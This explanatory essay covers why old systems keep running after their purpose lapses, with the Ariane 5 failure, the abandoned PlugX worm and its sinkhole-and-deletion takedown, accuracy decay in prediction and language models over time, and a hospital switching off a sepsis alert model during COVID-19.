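Whether removing an unused function is worthwhile depends partly on how much damage it could do if left in place, as some invented figures show. Suppose that removing it takes $50,000 of work and has a 2% chance of causing a fault that costs $1 million. The expected cost is $70,000. If the function stays, suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that something starts it by accident, at a cost of $460 million. Over nine years the expected cost is about $4.1 million, so removal is much cheaper. But if an automatic limit caps the damage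 at $7 million, the expected cost of keeping the function falls to about $63,000, slightly less than the cost of removing it. A firm with reliable limits therefore has less reason to remove old code, but a rocket has no equivalent limit because one failure destroys it.

Engineers can also disable a function first and delete it later. The Ariane team ended up making the changes it had originally avoided, as de Dalmau and Gigou, in *Ariane-5*, describe. It switched off alignment in flight along with every other function in the unit that the flight did not use, and it changed the error handling so that the processor would keep running. It also upgraded the simulator so that tests could include the unit's real processor. The failure added an estimated 288 million ECU to the cost of getting the rocket ready for service, according to ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption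 of flights* (1996). (The ECU was the forerunner of the euro.)

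## A computer worm abandoned by its operators

Knight Capital owned the servers that were losing it money, so its staff had both the right and the means to stop them. The operators of the PlugX spying program could also have stopped it, but they abandoned the server that controlled one version, and that version kept copying itself between computers through USB drives. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, took over the server's address for $7. Authorities in several countries later used the address to delete the program from thousands of other people's computers.

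### Nobody at the controls

PlugX, which has existed since 2008, lets someone remotely search an infected computer, copy its files and run commands on it. The version in this case is also a *worm*, a program that spreads without anyone directing it. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop this version. The group released it in 2020.

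On an infected drive, the worm hid the owner's files in a folder and left a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking the shortcut showed the files as usual but also installed the worm on the computer, which then infected other drives plugged into it. The worm also copied some of the computer's files to a hidden folder on each drive. In *Unplugging PlugX*, a talk about their work at Sekoia, Aimé and Meslay (2024) explain this as a way to reach *air-gapped* computers, which have no internet connection.

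Computers that had a connection contacted a control server at a fixed address and waited for commands. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023) reported outbreaks in countries as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana. All its samples contacted the same address.

Sekoia thinks the operators gave up the server because the worm had spread too widely for them to manage, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. This explanation is a guess, and the date they left is unknown. But the server did not respond when Sekoia checked it, and a stranger could get its address for a few dollars.

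The FBI seemed less sure that the owner had gone. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, sworn in December 2024, an agent described Mustang Panda as still deploying this version and warned that publicity might lead the group to alter it. The two accounts can both be true, because Mustang Panda was still breaking into European shipping companies in 2024, and Aimé and Meslay held one of the four control servers they knew of for the worm. The owner was still active but no longer controlled the machines that reported to this address.

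### Addresses are not machines

Sekoia set up a *sinkhole*, a server that replaces the control server and records whatever contacts it. The company expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but about 1,000 requests arrived every second. Over six months, Aimé and Meslay counted more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

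About 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infections, according to The Record. Many infections were in regions that matter to China's Belt and Road programme of foreign ports and railways, which might indicate the worm's purpose. Aimé and Meslay were wary of that conclusion because China invests almost everywhere and the worm had been spreading for nearly four years.

These figures count internet addresses rather than computers. Many providers change a household's address every few days or weeks, so one infected laptop can appear as dozens of addresses over six months. The figures can also undercount, because 200 infected computers in an office may share one address. Sekoia could not correct for either effect because the worm did not assign identifying numbers to the computers it infected.

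A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that exactly 100,000 computers were infected, each with its own address, and that each address changed once a week. In 26 weeks they would produce 2.6 million addresses without a single new infection. The daily count is therefore a better guide to the size of the problem than the six-month total, and Aimé and Meslay themselves called it "essentially a small botnet". (A *botnet* is a group of infected computers under common control.)

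The same problem affects a widely reported estimate that the worm was still infecting 20,000 machines a day. At that rate it would have infected another 3.6 million machines in six months, more than all the addresses Sekoia saw. Most of the 20,000 were probably machines already infected whose addresses had changed, so although the worm was certainly still spreading, nobody knows how fast.

### Leave it, delete it, or clean the drives too

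Sekoia could have just kept the sinkhole running. While it held the address, nobody else could easily use it to command the infected machines. But someone able to intercept the machines' traffic could still have sent them commands, and the protection would have ended if Sekoia stopped paying for the address. A malicious new owner would then have gained control of tens of thousands of computers at once, whereas nobody can take over a whole country's minefields this way.

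Waiting for infections to die out is also slow. According to *News & Insights* from the non-profit Shadowserver, the FBI and its partners set up a sinkhole in May 2018 for VPNFilter, a program that infected home and office routers. Shadowserver then sent daily reports to network owners and national security teams. Trend Micro's *VPNFilter Two Years Later* found that the number of infected networks fell from about 14,000 to 5,447. At that rate of decline, roughly 38% a year, the number would take more than ten years from the start to fall below 100. PlugX might last longer because it can infect new machines by itself.

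Sekoia's other two options involved sending something to the infected computers.

| Option | What it cleans | What it misses | What it might damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sinkhole only | Nothing | Every infected computer and drive | Nothing directly |
| Send the worm's own delete command | Computers that contact the server | All USB drives and air-gapped computers | Little, according to FBI tests |
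| Send a purpose-built cleaning program | Those computers and any infected drive plugged in at the time | Other drives and air-gapped computers | Folders and files on people's drives |

The delete command was technically the easy choice. It removed the worm's files and the settings that started it with the computer, then stopped the program and erased what was left. The same reply from the server worked on any infected computer. But a cleaned computer could catch the worm again from an infected drive. If an office computer has a 10% chance each week of having an infected drive plugged in, and someone opens the shortcut each time, it has a 65% chance of being infected again within ten weeks. A single round of deletion would therefore achieve little in such an office, and the server would have to keep sending the command.

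The cleaning program could also remove the worm from an attached drive and move the owner's files back to their original places. Aimé and Meslay described this as "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders on a stranger's drive. It also deleted the copies of documents that the worm had gathered in its hidden folder, which might have been the best evidence of what the worm had taken. The program could not clean drives that were unplugged when it ran. It did not stay on the computer to clean drives connected later, and a program that did would have started to resemble the worm.

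### Who may delete a stranger's software?

Sekoia was technically able to delete the worm but had no clear legal right to do so. American law makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages someone else's computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include impairing a program. A company that deleted PlugX on its own initiative could arguably have broken the same law as the hackers. The owners' permission would have been hard to get, because most did not know their computers were infected and Sekoia had only their IP addresses.

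Sekoia therefore proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's police or computer emergency team would decide whether to clean machines on its own networks, using tools supplied by Sekoia. This settled who was responsible, but the worm spread across borders, and each clean-up would cover only one country's networks.

The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation after Sekoia's report, and the French operation began on 18 July 2024, according to Security Affairs. Europol, the EU's police agency, passed the cleaning method to other countries. SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections* reports that within about a week, the operation had cleaned computers at roughly a hundred organisations in France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta.

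Sekoia built a website where officials could see the infections in their country and choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that, as of December 2024, 34 countries had asked for the sinkhole's records, 22 were interested in deleting the worm and ten had done so, mostly with the simple delete command. The server sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses.

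That is nearly 11 messages for each address. Some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected from a drive, so we can't tell from either number how many machines stayed clean. The campaign also seems to have missed most infections. If 15 countries had 80% of about 100,000 daily addresses, they averaged more than 5,000 each, but the ten countries in the campaign cleaned about 550 each. Either few of the worst-affected countries took part, or those that did cleaned only a small share of their networks.

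### Nine warrants in four months

The United States ran its part of the operation under a rule that allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal court districts. The FBI had used the same rule before. In early 2021 it sent a file to about 2,000 American computers infected with the botnet program Emotet, though thousands more had not yet received it, according to a Justice Department filing (2021). In another filing, the Justice Department (2021) sought permission to remove hackers' back doors from Microsoft Exchange email servers. In August 2023 the FBI deleted Qakbot, another botnet program, from victims' computers under a court order.

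The FBI first tested the PlugX delete command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or collect the contents of anyone's computer. The first warrant dates from 28 August 2024. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners asked for the computer's address and sent the delete command only if it was in the United States. The ninth and last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that month that the operation had by then removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks.

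The judge allowed the FBI to delete the worm before telling the computers' owners, because the hackers might have changed it if they had heard about the operation. The FBI then sent notices through internet providers, which could match addresses to customers. Owners need to know even if the deletion worked, because deleting the worm without telling them would remove the most obvious warning of a break-in. Senki's *PlugX Infections*, a security guide, advises anyone who finds PlugX to investigate the whole network, since the intruders may have other ways in.

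The American operation almost certainly ended before the infections did. The Justice Department affidavit states that at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and that "numerous" computers were still infected in mid-December 2024. It notes a "consistent rate of disinfection" after almost four months. If the FBI had been working through a fixed number of infected computers, the daily number of disinfections should have fallen as fewer remained. A steady rate suggests computers were catching the worm again, or that many rarely went online.

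The two operations together reached fewer than 10,000 addresses or computers, even if none of the American computers are among the 5,539 addresses in Sekoia's campaign. That is about a tenth of what the sinkhole recorded on an ordinary day in spring 2024. There seems to be no dated public count of infections since the operations ended. Senki gives an undated figure of about 9,000 devices, on a page that must be from July 2024 or later because it quotes the French announcement. If Senki used the same method as Sekoia's daily count, infections had fallen by about 90%. The known deletions are too few to explain that drop, so either many owners had cleaned or replaced their computers, or the two counts measured different things.

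### Stopping a system without its owner

The authorities needed a way to disable the worm, permission to do it and a list of where it was still active. Infected computers kept contacting PlugX's server, which provided part of the list, but air-gapped computers and unplugged drives never appeared on it. A program that never contacted other computers would have been far harder to find.

The worm could be disabled with a delete command that its operators had included on purpose, though they had not intended anyone else to be able to use it. Aimé and Meslay found that the worm had no strong way to check who was sending its commands. If the operators had required a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, Sekoia could still have taken over the address and counted the infections, but the worm would have rejected Sekoia's delete command.

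The same signature would have stopped a criminal who got the address first. As with the secret codes on mines, protection against hijackers also blocks genuine attempts to stop the system. Legitimate software could have a separate key that can only stop the system, held by a trusted outsider such as a regulator or an insurer. Someone who stole that key could interrupt the service but not take it over.

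A lease would not require an outsider to step in. If each copy of PlugX had deleted itself after 90 days without a valid reply from its operators, most of the computers would have been clean within three months of the operators' departure. But an old USB drive could still install a new copy with a fresh 90 days, so each copy would have to inherit the expiry date of the one that made it. Mustang Panda had little reason to take such care with other people's computers, but a company deploying software on its own network has reason to do so.

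Legal authority also has to last as long as the work does. Each American warrant ran for about two weeks, and continuing after that required a new application. This was a sensible limit on the police because it kept a judge involved in the use of an unusual power to alter private computers. But the worm doesn't expire, and a forgotten infected drive can still install it today.

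## Prediction models that lose accuracy with age

Prediction models tend to become less accurate with age, unlike the abandoned copies of PlugX, which still work as their authors intended. Researchers can measure this decline from old records, without waiting years for a model to age, as long as every record has a date.

### An old model against a fresh one

To check whether a model loses accuracy with age, researchers train it on data up to one date and test it on data from later periods. A lower score on the later data may only mean that the later examples are harder, so researchers also train a second model on data from the later period and give both models the same test. The gap between the two scores is the accuracy the first model loses by being out of date.

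Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, ran this comparison on eight tasks with GPT-2, an early language model. In one task, the model had to decide whether a tweet by an American politician came from a Republican or a Democrat. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
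|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 tweets | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| Trained on 2020 tweets | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The 2015 model scored 43 points lower on the 2020 tweets than on those from its own year. About 13 of those points reflect a harder test, since even the up-to-date model scored only 78.0 on the 2020 tweets. The other 29.6 are due to the older model's age, which left it performing about as well as random guessing. The effect of age is probably due in part to the change in party balance, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

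To compare tasks, Luu and colleagues boil such results down to a *temporal degradation score*. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on data from period t′ and tested on period t. They first calculate

D(t′→t) = −( S(t′→t) − S(t→t) ) × sign(t′ − t)

The bracket compares the mismatched model with a fresh one. The sign term is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. It makes D rise from negative to positive in a nearly straight line, whereas a graph of the losses alone would form a V, with no loss in the middle and growing losses on both sides. The slope of the best-fitting line is the number of points lost per step of mismatch, and the final score is the average slope over all test periods.

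The tweet figures allow a rough estimate. For the 2020 test, D is 48.4 − 78.0 = −29.6 for the 2015 model and zero for the 2020 model, a rise of 5.9 points a year. For the 2015 test, D is zero for the 2015 model and 91.4 − 45.8 = 45.6 for the 2020 model, a rise of 9.1 points a year. The average is 7.5. Luu and colleagues got 7.72 using all the years in between.

The score averages the losses of old models on new data with those of new models on old data, but only the first kind occurs in deployment. In this example the second kind was larger, so the score overstates how fast the tweet model would have decayed in deployment.

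Scores on the other tasks varied widely. Identifying which of three news organisations published an article scored 5.46, and summarising news scored 1.38. Predicting the star rating of a Yelp review scored 0.26, with no statistically reliable trend. Even on Twitter, deciding whether a name referred to a person, an organisation or a place scored only 0.96. How fast a model ages therefore depends on the task as well as the source of the text.

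### Slow decline, sudden failure and no decline

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied simpler models that predict numbers. Their 32 datasets, from four industries, covered delays at 15 American airports, closing prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They applied four standard methods to each dataset: linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

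They then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random start date, trained a model on the previous year's data and tested it after a random delay. They divided the model's mean squared error at that age by its mean squared error when new. A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so the typical error has grown by about 41%.

Accuracy decayed in 91% of the 128 method-dataset pairs. These pairs came from four methods and 32 hand-picked datasets, so the result doesn't show that 91% of deployed models decay, though it is often quoted that way. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the losses were. The ratio compares each model's performance with its own earlier performance, not with that of a newly trained model, so a month that was hard to predict could look like ageing. Random start dates should average out much of this problem, but not all of it.

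How the models lost accuracy is more useful to know than the 91% figure. In many cases the error grew gradually, sometimes with a temporary recovery. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to fail, although nothing in particular had changed in the data. A linear model with the same data and training period stayed accurate throughout.

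An ordinary weakness in a method can make a model's accuracy drop suddenly. A random forest, for instance, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest in that data. If it was trained on a year in which a share traded between 50 and 100, it may do well while the price rises to 95, but it will still predict about 100 when the price reaches 150. Even if the price rises steadily, this error appears only after the price passes 100. A year of good results is therefore weak evidence that the next year's will be good.

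In a third pattern, the median error hardly changed but the spread widened, so the worst predictions got much worse. An owner who tracked only the median would miss this change. In other cases, the error rose and fell in a 365-day cycle. The cycle was stronger, with higher peaks, for a neural network trained on three months of Basel weather than for the same network trained on a full year.

The errors of certain hospital and weather models stayed almost flat for several years, even though the hospital data drifted downwards. Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data alone are a poor signal for when to retrain. They also argue that the true causes of ageing lie in the models. But their results fit a more modest claim, that ageing depends on the combination of model and data, since the same data degraded one model but not another.

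### Accurate models can have further to fall

If the choice of model matters that much, an owner might pick one that stays accurate as it ages. Holzinger and Colletti tested this on the school portraits and on two collections of text. They trained each model on everything up to a cutoff year, tested it on every period before and after, and repeated this for successive cutoffs. They put the results in a grid they call a drift matrix, with one row for each cutoff and one column for each test period.

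On the portraits, the most accurate models lost the most accuracy. Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, averaged about 92.8% on the period they were trained through and about 79% on later years. The smallest of the plain networks, which have no built-in information about how pixels fit together, fell by only 7.1 points, from 69.3% to about 62%. Large image models that other organisations had already trained on huge collections fell by an amount in between, losing 7.9 to 10.4 points. The researchers left these models unchanged and added only a simple final layer.

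Holzinger and Colletti think that strong models rely on the details that best separate the classes in their own period, and that these details are the first to change. When they mapped which pixels mattered most, they found that the convolutional network relied mostly on small spots at the eyes, while the plain network used the whole frame. Their explanation is plausible but not settled, because on the portraits smaller networks also lost less accuracy than larger ones of the same type, so size may account for some of the difference.

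A slow rate of decay is of little use by itself. The convolutional network was still about ten points more accurate on data from later years than the smallest plain network was when new. This advantage disappeared only at the widest time gaps, where every model was close to guessing.

The text results give reason not to rank models by how well they age, because the same model can hold up on one task and decay on another. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the steadiest model in the study when predicting Amazon review ratings. But when sorting scientific papers into seven subjects, it was one of the two models that decayed most, losing 6.5 points while most lost about three.

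### Predicting next year's model

Another approach is to build a model for a future period without any data from it. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested several ways of doing this in *Temporal Generalization*. For news, they trained a language model further on each month's articles from 2012 to 2016 and saved a copy each time. They then tried to combine these copies into a model that would do well over the next 12 months. They also used four datasets with yearly data.

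One method averaged the parameters of past copies, the parameters being the millions of numbers that a model learns. Another extrapolated. If θ stands for the parameters, the simplest version is

θ(future) = θ(now) + α · ( θ(now) − θ(previous) )

This method extends the latest change in the same direction, and α sets how far. The obvious alternative to both methods is to use the latest copy unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over the following years.

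| Method | School portraits | News headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past copies | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |

The latest copy beat both methods on all four datasets in the table. Slightly shrinking all of that copy's parameters was the only trick that did no harm. It helped a little on news, but on the four datasets the tuning procedure selected a shrinkage factor of 1, which means no shrinkage.

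Extrapolation failed on news summaries even when the researchers used future data to choose the best α. That value was often negative, meaning the best step was backward. One reason is that many different sets of parameters can make a neural network behave the same way, so the path from one copy of the model to the next is partly accidental. Extrapolation worked well in a small artificial example with a linear model, where only one set of parameters fits. Madaan and colleagues also point out that without some assumption about how the world changes, the future can be arbitrarily different from the past.

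Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, assume that the future is likely to resemble some mixture of the years already on record, and they get better results. Their method, ADAPT, fits one model to each past year and one to the current year, then considers weighted mixtures of these models. It discards the mixtures that do badly on a held-out group of current patients. The remaining mixtures represent possible futures, and ADAPT calculates the single model whose worst result across them is least bad.

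They tested it on hospital records from the Boston area, predicting which patients with a mental health diagnosis would attempt suicide within a year. The records included a change of diagnostic coding system and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who makes an attempt than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. They define the effect of being Δ years old as the average, over test years t, of

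( AUC of a fresh model − AUC of a model Δ years older ) / ( AUC of the fresh model − 0.5 )

This is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that has gone.

| Method | Average AUC when fresh | Loss after two years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| One model on all past years | 0.800 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| Maximin, which guards against every past year equally | 0.730 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

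The score of a model trained on the current year alone fell by more than 17% over eight years. Maximin's score fell least in the long run, but it also started lowest. Applying ADAPT's eight-year loss to its average score when new gives about 0.79, so an eight-year-old ADAPT model would still rank patients better than a new Maximin model.

The two-year loss was almost the same, at 2.64%, when Xiong and colleagues applied the models to records from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. They acknowledge that an event with no precedent in the records would need other safeguards. Because the study measured how well models ranked patients in old records, it can't show whether slower decay would have prevented any suicide attempts.

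### Language models past their cutoff

A language model's *training cutoff* is the date of the newest text it learned from. For *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small language model on each year of web text in three collections that start in 2013 and run as late as 2025. Much as Luu and colleagues did, they measured how much worse each model did than the one trained on the test year's own text. This penalty grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It was larger for old models on new text, which is the situation deployed models face, than for new models on old text.

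Evidence about large commercial models is harder to interpret. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, gave models multiple-choice questions about upcoming events, such as the US president's approval rating on a given date. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of questions from before its release and 43% of questions from July and August 2024. They conclude that powerful models start out more accurate but lose accuracy faster.

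But the answers to many of the earlier questions could have been in GPT-4's training data, so part of the drop is the difference between recalling answers and forecasting them. Comparing GPT-4 with a newer model is a better test of aging. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released later, got only 39% on the same July and August questions. By that test, age had not reduced GPT-4's accuracy, though the two models differ in more than their dates.

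Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, from mid-2026. Both were worse at predicting which works a scientific paper would cite when the paper was newer, but did better on newer news questions. The news questions stop in 2020, long before the models' training ended, so the improvement is not evidence of how the models perform after their training cutoff. It shows that a model's score can rise or fall with the date of the test questions for reasons unrelated to the model's age.

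The cleanest recent evidence comes from *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of six open models, with one to eight billion parameters each, on web pages from after each model's training cutoff. They then tested the originals and the updated copies on the same questions from daily news. The updated copies' lead grew steadily as the questions became more recent, most clearly in the models that had learned most from the update.

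Making pretrained models larger does not seem to be enough to repair their decline on later text, according to a 2021 finding reported in the review of earlier work in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a model of nineteenth-century Polish. Models do seem to decline less when their subject matter changes little. Zhu and colleagues found that language models predicted new Wikipedia text about as well as old, but did worse on newer BBC news. GPT-4o classified about 98% of the Wikipedia pages in a sample as covering historical matters and 92% of the BBC articles as covering recent ones. The small losses on scientific papers in Holzinger and Colletti's study also fit this pattern, because the underlying pretrained model had already learned the vocabulary.

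Language models with a recent training cutoff can still give outdated answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes an earlier test of eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models often gave the old answer, apparently because older literature dominated their training data.

Owners can't reliably find out a model's age by asking it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoffs that developers publish with the answers models give and the dates at which their knowledge measurably changes. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer's date was August 2023, the model's own answer was 2021, and the test found changes in April and August 2023. Several other models also showed two changes, so their knowledge declined in stages rather than ending on one date.

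### What retraining renews

Retraining is the standard remedy, and it usually works if the new data include up-to-date labels. Luu and colleagues trained their 2015 tweet model further on tweets from 2020, without labels for the author's party. Its score on the 2020 test rose from 48.4 to 50.8. Training on 2020 tweets with party labels gave 78.0. The unlabelled tweets helped little because the model also needed to learn which kinds of tweets each party now wrote.

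Labels cost money, so it matters which ones an owner buys. Thomas and colleagues simulated spending a fixed budget on experts who classify software vulnerabilities. Spending it all on the latest year's data, instead of spreading it over every past year, raised the next year's accuracy by 2.63 percentage points on average. But when they updated language models on scientific papers, the most recent year was the best choice in only 12 of 18 cases.

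Some outcomes also take time to observe. A hospital that predicts suicide attempts within a year can't yet know that a patient it saw last month will get through the year without an attempt. However often the hospital retrains its model, some of the training data will be about a year old.

Retraining a large language model from scratch is very expensive, but updating an existing one costs much less. *TiC-LM* (2025) found that continued training, with some older data mixed in, nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years while using 2.6 times less computing power. In experiments by Öncel and colleagues, average scores on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of the originals.

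An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making some of its correct answers wrong. OLMo2-7B, for example, gained about 12 percentage points on true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, but while 25.3% of its answers changed from wrong to right, 13.1% changed from right to wrong. Anyone who relies on particular answers has to recheck them after every update.

This is one reason many hospitals have avoided automatic retraining. Vela and colleagues say it would need a signal for when to retrain, a reliable way to do it, and constant access to recent correct answers. Without retraining, an ageing model stays in use, but automatic retraining may put a model into use that nobody has checked.

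### How far the comparison with mines goes

Decay makes a prediction model worse, whereas rust can make a mine safer by disabling it. Drift studies record the exact age of every model, but none of those described here counted the people harmed. Casualty records for mines do count them, but seldom show how old the mine was. The size of a loss in accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the harm. A 30-point fall in accuracy at guessing a politician's party may hurt nobody, while a much smaller fall in ranking suicidal patients could lead to deaths, depending on what doctors do with the ranking.

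Old training data can also be useful. Researchers have built language models trained on no text from after a chosen year, so that hindsight can't improve their results in tests of financial forecasting. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a series of these models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Updating the 1999 model with later text would defeat its purpose.

In the reverse case, which is closer to the mine example, a model stays accurate but the reason for acting on its predictions goes away. Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and its booking system double-books any slot that is likely to stay empty. The clinic later hires more doctors and no longer needs to fill every slot. The model is as accurate as ever and would pass every test in this section, but the system still double-books, and patients wait unnecessarily.

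Retraining would not help the clinic, because the new data would only make the double-booking more precise. It could even hide how old the objective is. Vela and colleagues define a model's age as the time since its last training, so a model that the clinic updated last night counts as new, even if someone chose its target ten years ago.

A clinic could use the retraining date to check both the model's accuracy and its objective. Before anyone approves the updated model, the person responsible for bookings would have to confirm, through one more question on a form, that the clinic still wants to double-book. If nobody confirmed this, the system would stop double-booking.

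## Hospital sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a prediction model that warned staff when a patient might be developing *sepsis*, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model came from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could cope with. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient only three to four weeks earlier, whereas the models in the previous section mostly took years to become a problem.

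### From vital signs to an alert

Hospitals want the earliest possible warning of sepsis because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Epic's original model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees such tools, explains the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 out of 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time, so the hospital expected many false alerts from the start.

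The model is a logistic regression, which has this form:

chance of sepsis = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as temperature, each w is a weight fitted to past patients, and b sets the starting level. Each fact multiplies the patient's odds of sepsis. Epic's weights are proprietary. In an invented example where a fever multiplies the odds by 2.5, it would raise a patient's chance of sepsis from 3% to about 7%, which crosses the threshold and triggers an alert.

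That weight is right only if fever predicts sepsis as strongly in new patients as it did in past ones. COVID-19 also causes fever, and Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. The model would still have raised the odds of sepsis by the same factor when a patient had a fever.

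### Who could switch it off

The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision without having to wait for Epic to produce a new version. Michigan's nurses could report the problem to people who were able to act on it. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff had not read the emails identifying the fault, and Sekoia could reach the PlugX worm but had no clear right to delete it.

Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, recommend that other hospitals divide the work this way. Clinicians would report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement. The committee would make reporting easy, tell people how it handled the problems they reported, and keep a checklist of changes that might impair a model's performance.

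Relying on nurses to notice problems with a model works best when it raises too many alerts. Too few alerts don't bother staff, who may not notice the patients the model misses. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches, failed in this less noticeable way when it missed the swine flu epidemic.

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee "decommissioned" the sepsis model. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan was using the original model's alerts again by the time it moved to a new version in November 2024.

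### More alerts from fewer patients

Other hospitals saw the same surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. It used an alert threshold of 6 in all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table compares the weeks that began 21 days before and 21 days after the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

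| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | up 43% |
| Patients with an alert | 9.4% | 20.5% | 2.2 times as high |

The last row follows from the other two, since 1.43 times as many alerts divided among 0.65 times as many patients gives 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

Part of the alert rate rose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and patients admitted for procedures such as knee replacements seldom have sepsis. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14.4% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), not 20.5%. Having fewer healthy patients also can't increase the number of alerts, which rose by 410 a day.

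Those extra alerts could have been correct, because the patients who filled the beds may have been sicker. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence for this from five hospitals in one of the four systems. Between March and May 2020, 2,204 admissions involved presumed bacterial sepsis and another 1,469 involved sepsis caused by COVID-19. A third of the patients with COVID-19 sepsis died, compared with 14% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis. The medical definition of sepsis does not depend on which germ causes it, so an alert for a patient with COVID-19 sepsis was arguably correct.

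Even an accurate alert may have been of little use, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Over the whole of Shappell and colleagues' study, which ran to November 2022, 3.1% of patients with COVID-19 sepsis had a positive blood culture in their first two days, compared with 15.5% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis. If the scores were accurate but antibiotics were the wrong response, retraining the model would not have helped, and hospitals would have needed a different plan for what to do after an alert.

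Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't show what changed. Finding out would require comparing patients with the same score before and during the pandemic. If 8% of patients with a score of 8 developed sepsis in both periods, the model would have been working properly on a sicker group of people, which is covariate shift. If the share fell to 4%, the same score would have indicated a lower risk, which is concept drift. If the share held steady but far fewer of the cases were bacterial, the response to the alerts would have been out of date. Doctors would have to review a sample of records by hand, because the usual automatic definition of sepsis depends on who received cultures and antibiotics, and the pandemic may have changed that too.

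### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital can monitor a model at three points, and the evidence that arrives soonest tells it the least about accuracy.

| What to watch | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages, temperatures and diagnostic codes | Same day | Many changes do no harm, and some harmful ones do not show |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients with an alert | Same day | A rise may mean sicker patients or a worse model |
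| Outcomes, such as who developed sepsis | Days to a year later | Treatment changes them |

Watching inputs is a good way to catch technical changes. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, reports that when American medicine adopted a new system of diagnostic codes, one in six diagnostic categories at once became over 20% more or less common, though patients' health had not changed. In another case, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse after a hospital changed its data software, which then recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

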